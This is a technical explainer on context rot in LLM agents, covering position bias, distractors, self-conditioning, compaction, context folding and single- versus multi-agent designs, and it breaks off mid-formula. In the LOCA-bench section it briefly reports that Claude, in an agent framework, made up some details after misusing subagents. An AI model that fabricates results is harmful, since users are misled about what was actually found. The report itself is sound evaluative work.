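In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Information from an early token therefore has more routes through the layers to the answer, which favours the beginning of the input. Each layer also passes a token's own content directly to the next, which favours the end. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine these two effects with that of position encoding, which tracks word order. They derive a curve of influence by position in the input that is often U-shaped, lowest in the middle. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds another cause, the "attention sink", in which models give the first few tokens a disproportionate share of attention, whatever they mean.

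*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports that a theory of this kind predicted the influence of different positions in trained models, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. It also describes how Hsieh and colleagues estimated how much of the attention depended on position alone and subtracted it, after which the models made significantly better use of the middle of the context. So a passage's position can do harm by itself, although Chroma saw no notable effect of position on simple lookups with 2025 models.

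If position is the cause, the facts that the agent misses depend on the order of the documents, so shuffling them changes the errors. A fresh window only partly fixes this, because the agent can still miss facts in the middle of a shorter context. Changing the order also takes much less computation than starting subagents.

### Distractors and outdated facts

Chroma found that distractors did more harm in longer inputs. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. Every irrelevant passage gets some attention score, and the more of these passages there are, the higher the top score among them is likely to be. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. The right passage's score doesn't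 rise as passages are added, so an irrelevant one may eventually outscore it. This differs from thin attention, where the right passage can have the top score and still get too little weight. The paper's theorem describes an idealised model, and Chroma's experiments show that distractors cause errors but not that they do so in this way.

An older version of the same fact is an especially strong distractor. In the *Unable to Forget* (2025) experiment, a model reads a stream of values in which later entries replace earlier ones, then has to give the latest value. According to the summary in *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy falls steadily towards zero with the logarithm of the number of old values. The right answer comes immediately before the question, so distance to the answer can't explain the decline.

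When there are few old values, the model's wrong answers tend to be values from just before the latest. As the number grows, it gives much older ones, and eventually values that were never in the list. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models, and in every one, old values interfered with new ones more than new ones interfered with old. When the models failed to give the newer value, they refused to answer only 8.6% of the time, so a user would rarely get a warning. Psychologists call a similar effect in people proactive interference. The difference, as *When Context Changes* (2026) points out, is that both statements remain fully visible to the model. The old statement competes with the new one even though the model still has both.

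This is the easiest cause to recognise, because the wrong answer is usually somewhere in the context, and searching the saved prompt for it takes seconds. The wrong answer may be last year's revenue, a figure from an earlier draft, or the old path of a file that has moved.

A fresh window helps only if the old version of the information stays out of it. Careless division can make things worse. If one subagent reads the original report and another reads the correction, the first will return the old figure with no sign that a newer one exists. Removing or labelling the old version deals with the cause.

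### Training on mostly shorter inputs

A model gets far less training in relating distant tokens than close ones. Most training texts are short, and even a long text of L tokens contains L − 1 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is L − 1 tokens apart. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this leaves a model's usable context length well below the advertised one.

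The original evidence was a correlation. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compared models trained on inputs of up to 2,000 tokens with models trained on up to 4,000. Both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in training, so how often the distance occurred mattered more than the maximum input length.

*Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a text's length from the effect of its position numbers. An indexer is a small component that selects which earlier tokens the main model should attend to. One trained on 8,000-token inputs worked well at that length. At 32,000 tokens, it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1,098%, and the model recovered none of eight passcodes hidden in the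 input. When the researchers compressed the indexer's position numbers and changed nothing else, the rise in perplexity shrank to 1.71% and the model recovered all eight passcodes. The text was no shorter, so the unfamiliar position numbers had caused nearly all of the damage. Training on longer inputs still gave a slightly better result.

Du's test with masked filler supports the same conclusion, since little changed in it except the position numbers. Both results come from small models or components. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval scores suggest that its developers have largely solved the problem for lookups, but it may still affect less practised operations, such as comparing distant passages.

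If performance drops beyond a certain context length with any kind of filler, in any order, that is a sign that length itself is the problem. A fresh window fixes this as long as each subagent's own context stays below that length.

### The agent's own errors

The r^H formula for a task of H steps assumes that every step has the same reliability, r. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) reports that reliability falls during a task, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

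The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically count against later turns.

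Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is plausible after a series of mistakes.

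Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct answers over plausible continuations. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped by making them approach each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Asking models to recheck their work was less effective. It helped Gemma models at first, but the longer answers used up their context window sooner, and it hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models. Showing models only the most recent turns worked well, though in this task a model needs only the latest total from its history.

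The causal evidence is strong for models that answer without reasoning, but much weaker for real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier one, or may be making it anew because the task is too hard.

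The typical record contains an early wrong assumption followed by steps that build on it, or the same failed query repeated in slightly different words. A tester can correct the first mistake in the saved history and rerun the agent from there. If the agent recovers, a fresh window should help too, provided the orchestrator doesn't copy the mistake into the brief.

### Search agents that stop too early

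An agent's history can also do harm when it contains no false statements, only many searches that found nothing. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents answered hard search questions from BrowseComp (100 questions), BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch. Each had up to 100 turns, and most experiments ran five times.

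Another model sorted the runs by whether the agent gave up, answered while admitting doubt in its final reasoning, answered confidently, or ran out of room or turns. These labels agreed with human judgement on 98.7% of 300 runs. Xia and colleagues call giving up and doubtful wrong answers "inconclusive search failures". On BrowseComp, these made up between 81% and 88% of each model's failures, and no run reached the limit of its window or its turns. They were also common when a model failed a question it usually got right, which suggests that the agents stopped too soon. On xbench-DeepSearch, however, confident wrong answers were at least as common as inconclusive failures for most of the models.

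Next, the researchers labelled each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it was repeatedly failing or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggling generally ended inconclusively more often. Longer runs also tended to end inconclusively more often than shorter ones with similar amounts of struggling. These correlations don't show that length or struggling causes failure, because a hard question would produce all three. Telling the agents to keep searching, up to twice per run, made almost no difference. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the rate of inconclusive failures fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

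Changing the context had a much larger effect. Xia and colleagues tried seven methods, including three forms of compaction and one that uses subagents. The first four columns of figures show results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, and the last two show average accuracy over all three benchmarks. All figures except tool calls are percentages.

| Change to the context | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls per question | Qwen3.5, average | GLM-4.7, average |
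|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summarise at a set length | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Summarise every 10 turns | 46.6 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| Summarise when struggling | 45.8 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 53.4 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Drop all but the last tool result at a set length | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep tool results from the last 3 turns only | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
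| Keep the last 3 turns' results and summarise at a set length | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Use subagents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Every method made the agents search for longer and raised accuracy, but accuracy rose much less than inconclusive failures fell. When reaching a set context length triggered a summary, inconclusive failures fell by 51 percentage points, while correct answers rose by about 12 and runs with no answer rose by 38. Lowering that length from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 cut inconclusive failures from 20.2% to 2.4% but raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 46.6%.

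These experiments show that a shorter context keeps agents searching. They don't show whether the length or the record of failed attempts was making them stop, because a summary both shortens the context and removes the record. The table suggests that the record matters. With the same 32,000-token trigger, dropping old tool results left 19.4% of runs inconclusive, while summarizing the whole history left 2.4%. Dropping tool results keeps the agent's own pessimistic reasoning in the context. The difference was larger for GLM-4.7, at 33.6% against 1.4%. Keeping earlier reasoning may also be why reasoning didn't protect these agents as it protected the models in Sinha's sums, where the software deleted it.

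Subagents were the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. GLM-5.0 was tested only on BrowseComp, where subagents raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 60.0%. Keeping three turns and summarising raised it to 54.2%. Xia and colleagues conclude that subagents suit models with stronger agentic ability. That is plausible, since the main agent has to decide when to delegate, but the conclusion is based on only three models. Also, without any context management, GLM-4.7 scored only 2.6 points below Qwen3.5 on average.

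Subagents also used more than twice as many tool calls as the unmodified agent, so some of their gain may come from searching more. To test another use of the extra calls, Xia and colleagues ran the unmodified agent eight times per question, discarded the runs that gave up or admitted doubt, and picked an answer from the rest. Discarding those runs added 2.6 to 4.9 points to average accuracy, depending on the model and how they picked the answer. At similar numbers of tool calls, the best context method still beat the repeated runs on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where inconclusive failures were common, but the repeated runs did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch, where such failures were rarer.

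## Try the remedies that keep a single context

In Xia and colleagues' search experiments, the best single-context method performed nearly as well as subagents with one model and better than them with another. Single-context methods need no briefs or orchestrator, so they are worth trying first.

A single agent can fetch less, clear old tool results, keep notes in files, compact its history, or fold a finished subtask into a summary. Most of these change the text that the program sends with each call, which affects prompt caching. Anthropic's *prompt caching* explains that a change anywhere in the cached text forces the server to recompute everything after it. Deleting text from the middle therefore makes the next call slower and more expensive than adding text at the end.

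| Remedy | What leaves the context | How the agent can get it back | Effect on the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch less | nothing, since the unneeded text never enters | fetch more | none |
| Clear old tool results | the output of earlier tool calls | repeat the call | lost from the first cleared result onward |
| Keep notes in files | nothing, unless combined with clearing or compaction | open the file | none, since new text goes at the end |
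| Compact the history | all earlier turns, except any kept word for word | reopen the sources, or read notes or a saved log | lost for the conversation, which is now short |
| Fold a subtask | the steps of the subtask | redo the subtask | kept up to the point where the subtask began |

### Fetch less

An agent can search a 10,000-token report and open only the lines around a match, which may take 100 tokens. It can also use programmatic tool calling, in which it writes a short program that calls the tools, filters their output and prints only the result. Developers can package instructions as skills, which the agent loads only when it needs them.

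A filter can remove something nobody knew would matter, such as a footnote saying that the company later restated its revenue. The agent could fetch the footnote, but it has no reason to look for it.

### Clear old tool results

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. The setting keeps the three most recent results. It also keeps the tool calls themselves, so the context still shows that the model opened report 7, and the model can open it again. Each clearing invalidates the cache, so developers can set a minimum number of tokens to clear at a time.

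*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of clearing, which the paper calls masking, with summarising. The agent attempted 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The masking version hid all tool output older than ten turns but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The other summarised 21 turns at a time and left the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

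| Model | Full history | Old results masked | History summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

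In four of the five rows, masking did about as well as summarising, and both usually halved the cost. But in the last row, both remedies made the reasoning version of Gemini significantly worse, and summarising lowered its score by nine points.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures the signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop. Longer runs helped Xia's search agents, which gave up too early, but they mostly waste money when a coding agent is stuck.

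The number of turns to keep needs tuning. Keeping ten worked well in one agent program, but another performed much worse until the researchers raised the number to 58. Masking also suits software work, because the agent often needs only recent output. But when an agent reads 40 reports, the first matters as much as the last, so the agent has to write down its findings before the program clears the text.

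### Keep notes in files

A notes file doesn't shorten the context by itself, but it makes clearing much safer. Anthropic's system can warn the model when the context is approaching the clearing threshold, so the model can save what it still needs.

The context of Isabella He's agent peaked at 335,279 tokens. If the program had cleared the first four documents once the agent had its note on them, the peak would have been about 170,000 tokens, and the run would have fitted in a 200,000-token window.

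Notes can also preserve mistakes. If an agent writes down the wrong year's revenue, it will rely on that figure later, when the report is no longer in its context. Each note should therefore include the figure's location in the document so that the agent can check it quickly.

### Compact the history

Compaction replaces both the agent's reasoning and the tool output with a summary of a few thousand tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that keeps the most recent turns word for word. The call that writes the summary can still use the cache because it sends the old history unchanged and adds one instruction at the end. The next call has to build a new but short cache for the conversation.

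The hard part is choosing when to compact. Many systems do it when the context fills a set share of the window, often 70–90% according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) that this is too late, because by then dead ends and outdated results have been influencing the model for many steps. With a million-token window, a system set to compact at 90% waits until the context reaches 900,000 tokens.

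Compacting more often, at fixed intervals, has the opposite problem, because the summary may come in the middle of a piece of work. In one of Li's examples, a search agent had to establish four facts and combine them to name a mushroom. A badly timed summary wiped out the facts the agent had already verified, and it guessed the wrong mushroom. The team also tracked a small Qwen model's answers to competition mathematics problems across repeated summaries. Of the 2,495 times an answer switched between right and wrong after a summary, 40.4% were from right to wrong.

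In Li's alternative, called SelfCompact, the agent decides. At intervals, the program adds a short questionnaire to the conversation. A search agent may compact only if all of these hold:

- it has just finished a step and is not in the middle of a thought
- three to five facts, each with a quotation, would be enough to continue from
- it has learned something since the last summary
- it is not stuck, meaning that its recent searches have not all come back empty

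Any "yes" without evidence from the conversation counts as a "no". If the agent passes, the same model writes the summary, then continues from the summary and the original question. Otherwise, the program removes the questionnaire and the agent carries on. The method requires no training.

Li and colleagues tested three open models on 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

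| Model | No compaction | Summary at 30% of the window | Only the last three turns kept | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 41.5 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 59.2 |

The questionnaire matters more than letting the model choose when to compact. When GLM could compact at any point but without the questions, it scored 41.0%, no better than with fixed summaries. Keeping only the last three turns did as well as summarising at a fixed point, which fits Lindenbauer's results.

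I would be more cautious about the explanation than about the scores.

The settings allow only one summary per search, whereas the fixed-interval agents in the worked examples made four. Part of the gain may therefore come from summarising less often. The description of the timing is also inconsistent. The stated rule forces a summary at 30% of the window, about 59,000 tokens for MiniMax, but in the examples MiniMax summarised at between 70,000 and 119,000 tokens.

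On mathematics, Li and colleagues report that SelfCompact scored up to 18.1 points higher than no compaction, but without compaction the model could write only 16,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 93,000 for SelfCompact. SelfCompact's average gain over fixed summaries at nearly equal length was 1.5 to 7.2 points. Li and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, which may judge well when to compact without a questionnaire.

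### Fold finished subtasks

Context folding gives the agent two tools. *Branch* opens a subtask, and *return* ends it with a short message about the outcome. The program then removes every step in between from the context. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a special kind of multi-agent system, and it is close to the "fork" in Anthropic's toolkit. A branch starts with everything in the main context, so an incomplete brief does less harm than it would to an ordinary subagent, but the return message can still leave something out. Branches normally run one at a time, and when one ends, the program goes back to text that is already cached.

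Sun and colleagues tested a 36-billion-parameter open model on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, before and after training it on 680 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Context limit (tokens) | Untrained | Trained on final answers | Trained with folding penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 327,680 | 47.8 | 54.0 | – |
| Summarise when full | 32,768 | 38.6 | 52.7 | – |
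| Fold | 32,768 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

Without training, folding did worse than keeping everything. When both methods received the same training, folding scored 2.7 points higher, a difference of four questions. The larger gain required penalizing the agent for reading long material in the main context, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls. The resulting agent kept its main context to about 8,000 tokens while processing over 100,000. It also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the trained agent that kept everything, so some of its advantage may come from searching more.

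A developer who adds these two tools to an untrained model shouldn't expect the 62%. *AgentFold* (2025) describes a finer-grained version, in which the agent chooses at each step whether to condense only the latest step or merge a whole finished subtask into one summary.

### LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) compares several of these remedies on live agent tasks. In one of the 15 tasks, the agent collects exam details from a university's course site and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program enlarges the environment by adding courses, announcements and emails. The environment's size, measured by the tokens in all the tool output an agent would need to read, ranges from 8,000 to 256,000. At each size, each model attempts five versions of every task, or 75 runs, and a script checks the final result.

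Every model did much worse in the largest environment than in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, GPT-5.2 from 72.0% to 21.3% and Kimi K2 from 74.7% to 2.7%. Some agents stopped exploring too soon, including one that read the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and concluded that there was none. A different agent correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

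However, more courses can also mean more exams to enter, so the agent may have more to do as well as more to read. Claude's decline also partly reflects overflow. Its runs at the 128,000-token length averaged 433,000 tokens, which exceeded its 200,000-token window, so the program cut off the oldest text.

The remedies were tested at 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Score at 8,000 | Score at 128,000 | Clear tool results | Compact | Notes in files | Show remaining room | Call tools from code |
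|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 34.0 | – | – | – | – | 40.0 |

With 75 runs, a gap of three or four points is a difference of only two or three runs. Calling tools from code stands out because it helped all four models and also shortened their runs. A program that loops through every page of a catalogue doesn't stop after the first 100 products. Anthropic's version of the method raised Claude to 49.3%. Even so, the method recovered no more than about a third of what any model had lost since 8,000 tokens.

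The figures for clearing and compaction probably understate what those remedies can do. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, both remedies started only at 200,000 tokens, but the unmodified runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so in many runs the remedies may never have started.

Zeng and colleagues also ran Claude in Anthropic's ready-made agent framework, which includes compaction and subagents. Its score fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs, Claude started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and made up some of the details. That model is a year old, but the result is a good reason not to assume that making subagents available will help.

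### When a summary drops a constraint

Suppose the user of the 40-report agent looks at the first results and tells it to use the restated figure where a company has restated its revenue. The agent follows this instruction for 20 reports and then compacts. The summary reads, "Collecting 2025 revenue from 40 reports. Twenty done, figures saved. Next: report 21." The summary is accurate but omits the instruction, so from report 21 on, the agent takes the first revenue figure it finds.

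When a compaction summary drops a rule, the errors begin right after that compaction and all break the same rule, so the first check is to compare accuracy before and after each summary. A tester can also list the constraints in advance and look for each one in every summary. That doesn't work with OpenAI's built-in compaction, which returns an encrypted item that people can't read. In that case, the tester can ask the model which rules apply to the figures in a copy of the compacted conversation, then discard the copy.

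A developer can confirm the cause by running the next step several times from the full saved history, from the summary, and from the summary with the missing constraint put back. If the figure is repeatedly wrong only with the original summary, the missing constraint caused the error.

Constraints are safest outside the text that gets summarised, either in the standing instructions or in a file that the agent rereads after each compaction. SelfCompact always keeps the original question, but that wouldn't protect an instruction the user added later. Anthropic lets developers replace the default summary prompt with their own. The new prompt should still include the default's request for constraints and decisions.

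A summary can also keep too much. In another of Li's examples, an agent had to identify a musician, and four summaries in a row included names the agent had already ruled out. It kept going back to them until it ran out of searches. The agent found the answer when it had a single summary that kept the clues and left out the rejected names.

### When one context is enough for the 40 reports

If a search tool can reliably find the right passage in each report, fetching only those passages may solve the whole problem. Forty passages of 100 tokens total 4,000 tokens, so there is little reason to divide the reading.

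If the agent has to read the reports in full, clearing old reports and keeping notes should be enough, as long as it can extract each fact when it reads the report. After each report, it saves the figure, unit, year and page to a file. If the program clears old reports whenever the context passes 50,000 tokens, the context peaks at around 60,000, close to the eight subagents' peak of 50,000. The agent can also reopen report 4 if report 31 corrects it, whereas subagents with five reports each might never connect the two.

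Compaction alone is a poor fit for this task, which depends on 40 figures. Anthropic advises against it when a task requires precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables. Once the figures are in the file, compacting the agent's reasoning is safe.

A single context is less suitable if the agent can't tell what matters in a report until it has read the others, because it would have to keep reopening documents it had cleared. It may also be too slow, since one agent reads the reports one after another. Otherwise, the choice depends on the earlier test, in which the agent got 30 facts right with everything in its context and 39 with only the needed passages. If clearing documents and keeping notes raise the score to 38, subagents could gain about one more fact, but their hand-offs could lose several.

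## Decide whether the task can be divided

Subagents are worth considering when an agent still makes too many errors after clearing old documents and keeping notes. They can divide the 40 reports among themselves because an agent can take the fact from one report without seeing the other 39. Many tasks can't be divided this way, and the companies that build agents have publicly disagreed about which ones can.

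### The argument for one agent

In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". It rests on two principles. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work, including every tool call and result, because a single message leaves too much out. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. *Cognition / Devin*, an online guide to the company's approach, explains that a subagent given only a short message about its subtask doesn't know what other agents decided earlier, so it misunderstands what the subtask requires.

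Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The background looks like Super Mario, the bird doesn't move like the one in the game, and the orchestrator has to combine two mismatched pieces. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, points out that giving both subagents the original request also fails, though less visibly. Both subagents then know which game they are copying, but neither can see how the other is drawing it, so the bird and the background end up in different styles.

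The second failure is harder to prevent. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares dividing a task to a game of telephone, in which information disappears as people pass it on. A longer brief helps with that, but it can't settle conflicts between decisions made after the orchestrator writes it. Only an agent that sees the others' work as it happens could avoid those conflicts, and reading all that work would mean it no longer had a short context.

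Yan concluded that in 2025 "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems". Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* supports him on code, reporting that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Both agents in that study had to contribute code, so the finding applies to agents that split the writing and much less to a subagent that looks something up and reports back.

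Cognition announced in April 2026 that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now uses several agents in a few specific ways. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises these uses. One agent writes code and a separate one reviews it. A small, fast model consults a larger, more expensive one when it needs help, an arrangement Cognition calls a "smart friend". Agents also delegate work down a hierarchy. In each case, only one agent at a time makes changes, and the others contribute information or judgement. So Cognition has dropped the blanket advice in the title of its earlier post but has kept the argument about conflicting decisions.

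### Reading and writing

Defenders of subagents reply that Yan's argument is about writing. Agents that only read documents don't change them, so they avoid the conflicts that can arise when two agents edit the same program. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, made this argument in response to Yan's post and Anthropic's description of its own multi-agent research system. According to Plushcap's summary of the response, Yan's company and Anthropic agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both think an agent's reliability depends on giving it the right context, and both find systems that mostly read easier to manage than systems that mostly write.

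Floyd uses a slightly different test, which is whether the parts of a task depend on each other. Looking up the board members of the S&P 500 companies divides well because one company's answer doesn't affect another's, while writing a program doesn't because the decisions made in its different parts have to agree. This seems a better test than whether the task is reading or writing, because reading also involves decisions. A subagent looking for a company's 2025 revenue has to decide whether "2025" means the calendar year or the company's financial year, whether to use the restated figure, and whether to include a business the company sold in June. If eight subagents decide these things differently, the 40 figures in the table will be accurate but not comparable.

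A person can foresee most of these questions. The orchestrator can open two or three reports, see how they present revenue, and put the rules in every brief. This works less well for code, because programmers make many of their decisions only when they reach the relevant line.

Many tasks contain both kinds of work, and an agent can handle each differently. For a market survey, subagents can do the reading, while one agent receives their findings, decides on the structure and writes the whole text. This is compatible with Cognition's current rule.

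### Anthropic's advice to merge subagents

Anthropic's most recent guidance, *Building agents* (October 2026), recommends using fewer subagents, even though the company sells them as a feature and uses them in its own research system. The guidance draws on Anthropic's work with large business customers. Many of them had built an agent in layers: a classifier to sort requests, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different kinds of user, and an orchestrator on top. Often the design followed the customer's organisation chart, with a subagent for each team.

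Anthropic's engineers found that current models no longer needed most of this structure. They recommend combining the routers, planners and subject specialists into a single agent loop that loads skills as needed. In several deployments, this design frequently gave better answers than a set of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. It also frequently beat a single agent with all its instructions in one long prompt. One customer's agent had a dozen specialists, which slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic thinks clear standing instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most uses of many such systems.

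The guidance still recommends subagents in three situations:

- a single agent measurably gets worse because its context has filled up
- several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the program can discard afterwards
- a single agent struggles to choose between its tools, or its standing instructions conflict

It also calls subagents effective for checking work and for giving different parts of a system different permissions.

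The advice concerns a different problem from the 40 reports. A router or planner sits between the user and the agent doing the work, and removing it shortens the chain without adding much text to the context. Removing a subagent that reads 50,000 tokens and returns 1,000 would put all 50,000 in the main context. Anthropic's first two conditions describe this kind of subagent fairly well. The word "measurably" is useful because a developer has to compare full and trimmed prompts to know whether the first condition holds.

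### Five designs on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who measured how much source text fills a search agent's prompt.) They kept the instructions and tools the same and varied the model and the way the agents worked together. In a longer version of the paper, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe five designs:

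- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose outputs the program joins without comparing them
- an orchestrator with three subagents, working in up to five rounds
- three agents that debate over three rounds
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between subagents

Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families ran in all five designs on four benchmarks, which makes 180 configurations. Eight of the models ran on two further benchmarks, for another 80. The table shows the average score of the single agents and how far three of the other designs scored above or below it. The differences are relative, so a rise of 80.8% on Finance-Agent means the score went from 34.9% to 63.1%.

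| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Orchestrator | Debate | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | research for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | hard search questions | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
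| SWE-bench Verified | software problems | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |

The hybrid did least badly on PlanCraft and still lost 39.1%, so every design with several agents did much worse there than one agent.

Individual runs suggest why finance and planning had such different results. On a finance question, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, then other sources one by one, without covering enough of them. When an orchestrator divided the work, one subagent covered regulation and news, another the filings and a third the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into place, and craft. The orchestrator assigned the recipe look-up to one subagent, an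 inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third subagent did anything useful, because the look-up took just one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues conclude that what matters is how well a task divides. That fits the examples, but they reached this conclusion by examining the runs after they had the scores. Their complexity score, based partly on how badly several agents did on each benchmark, is almost the same for Finance-Agent and PlanCraft (0.41 and 0.42). Developers can't look up how well a new task divides, so they have to work it out from the task itself.

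The designs also did different amounts of work. According to the paper, the maximum number of iterations was matched by giving the single agent proportionally more steps. But the listed settings allowed the single agent at most 10 steps, while an orchestrator's three subagents could take three steps each in each of five rounds, or 45 in all. In practice, the single agents averaged 7.2 turns and the orchestrated groups 27.7. The reported success rates per 1,000 tokens imply that the orchestrated groups used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from doing more research rather than from dividing it. The loss in planning becomes more convincing, because the groups did worse even with more steps.

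Of the six, BrowseComp-Plus is the closest to long reading, and an orchestrator made no difference there on average. Xia and colleagues found large gains from subagents on similar questions with some models. The most likely reason is that Xia's agents could take up to 100 turns and filled their contexts with failed searches, while an agent that stops after ten steps has little chance to do so. Kim's experiments measure the drawbacks of coordination but provide much less evidence about the benefits of a shorter context.

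### The 45% threshold

The paper's best-known result is a rule of thumb: if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations that predicts each one's score from properties such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Two of its coefficients give the threshold. If s is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

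0.040 − 0.236 × s

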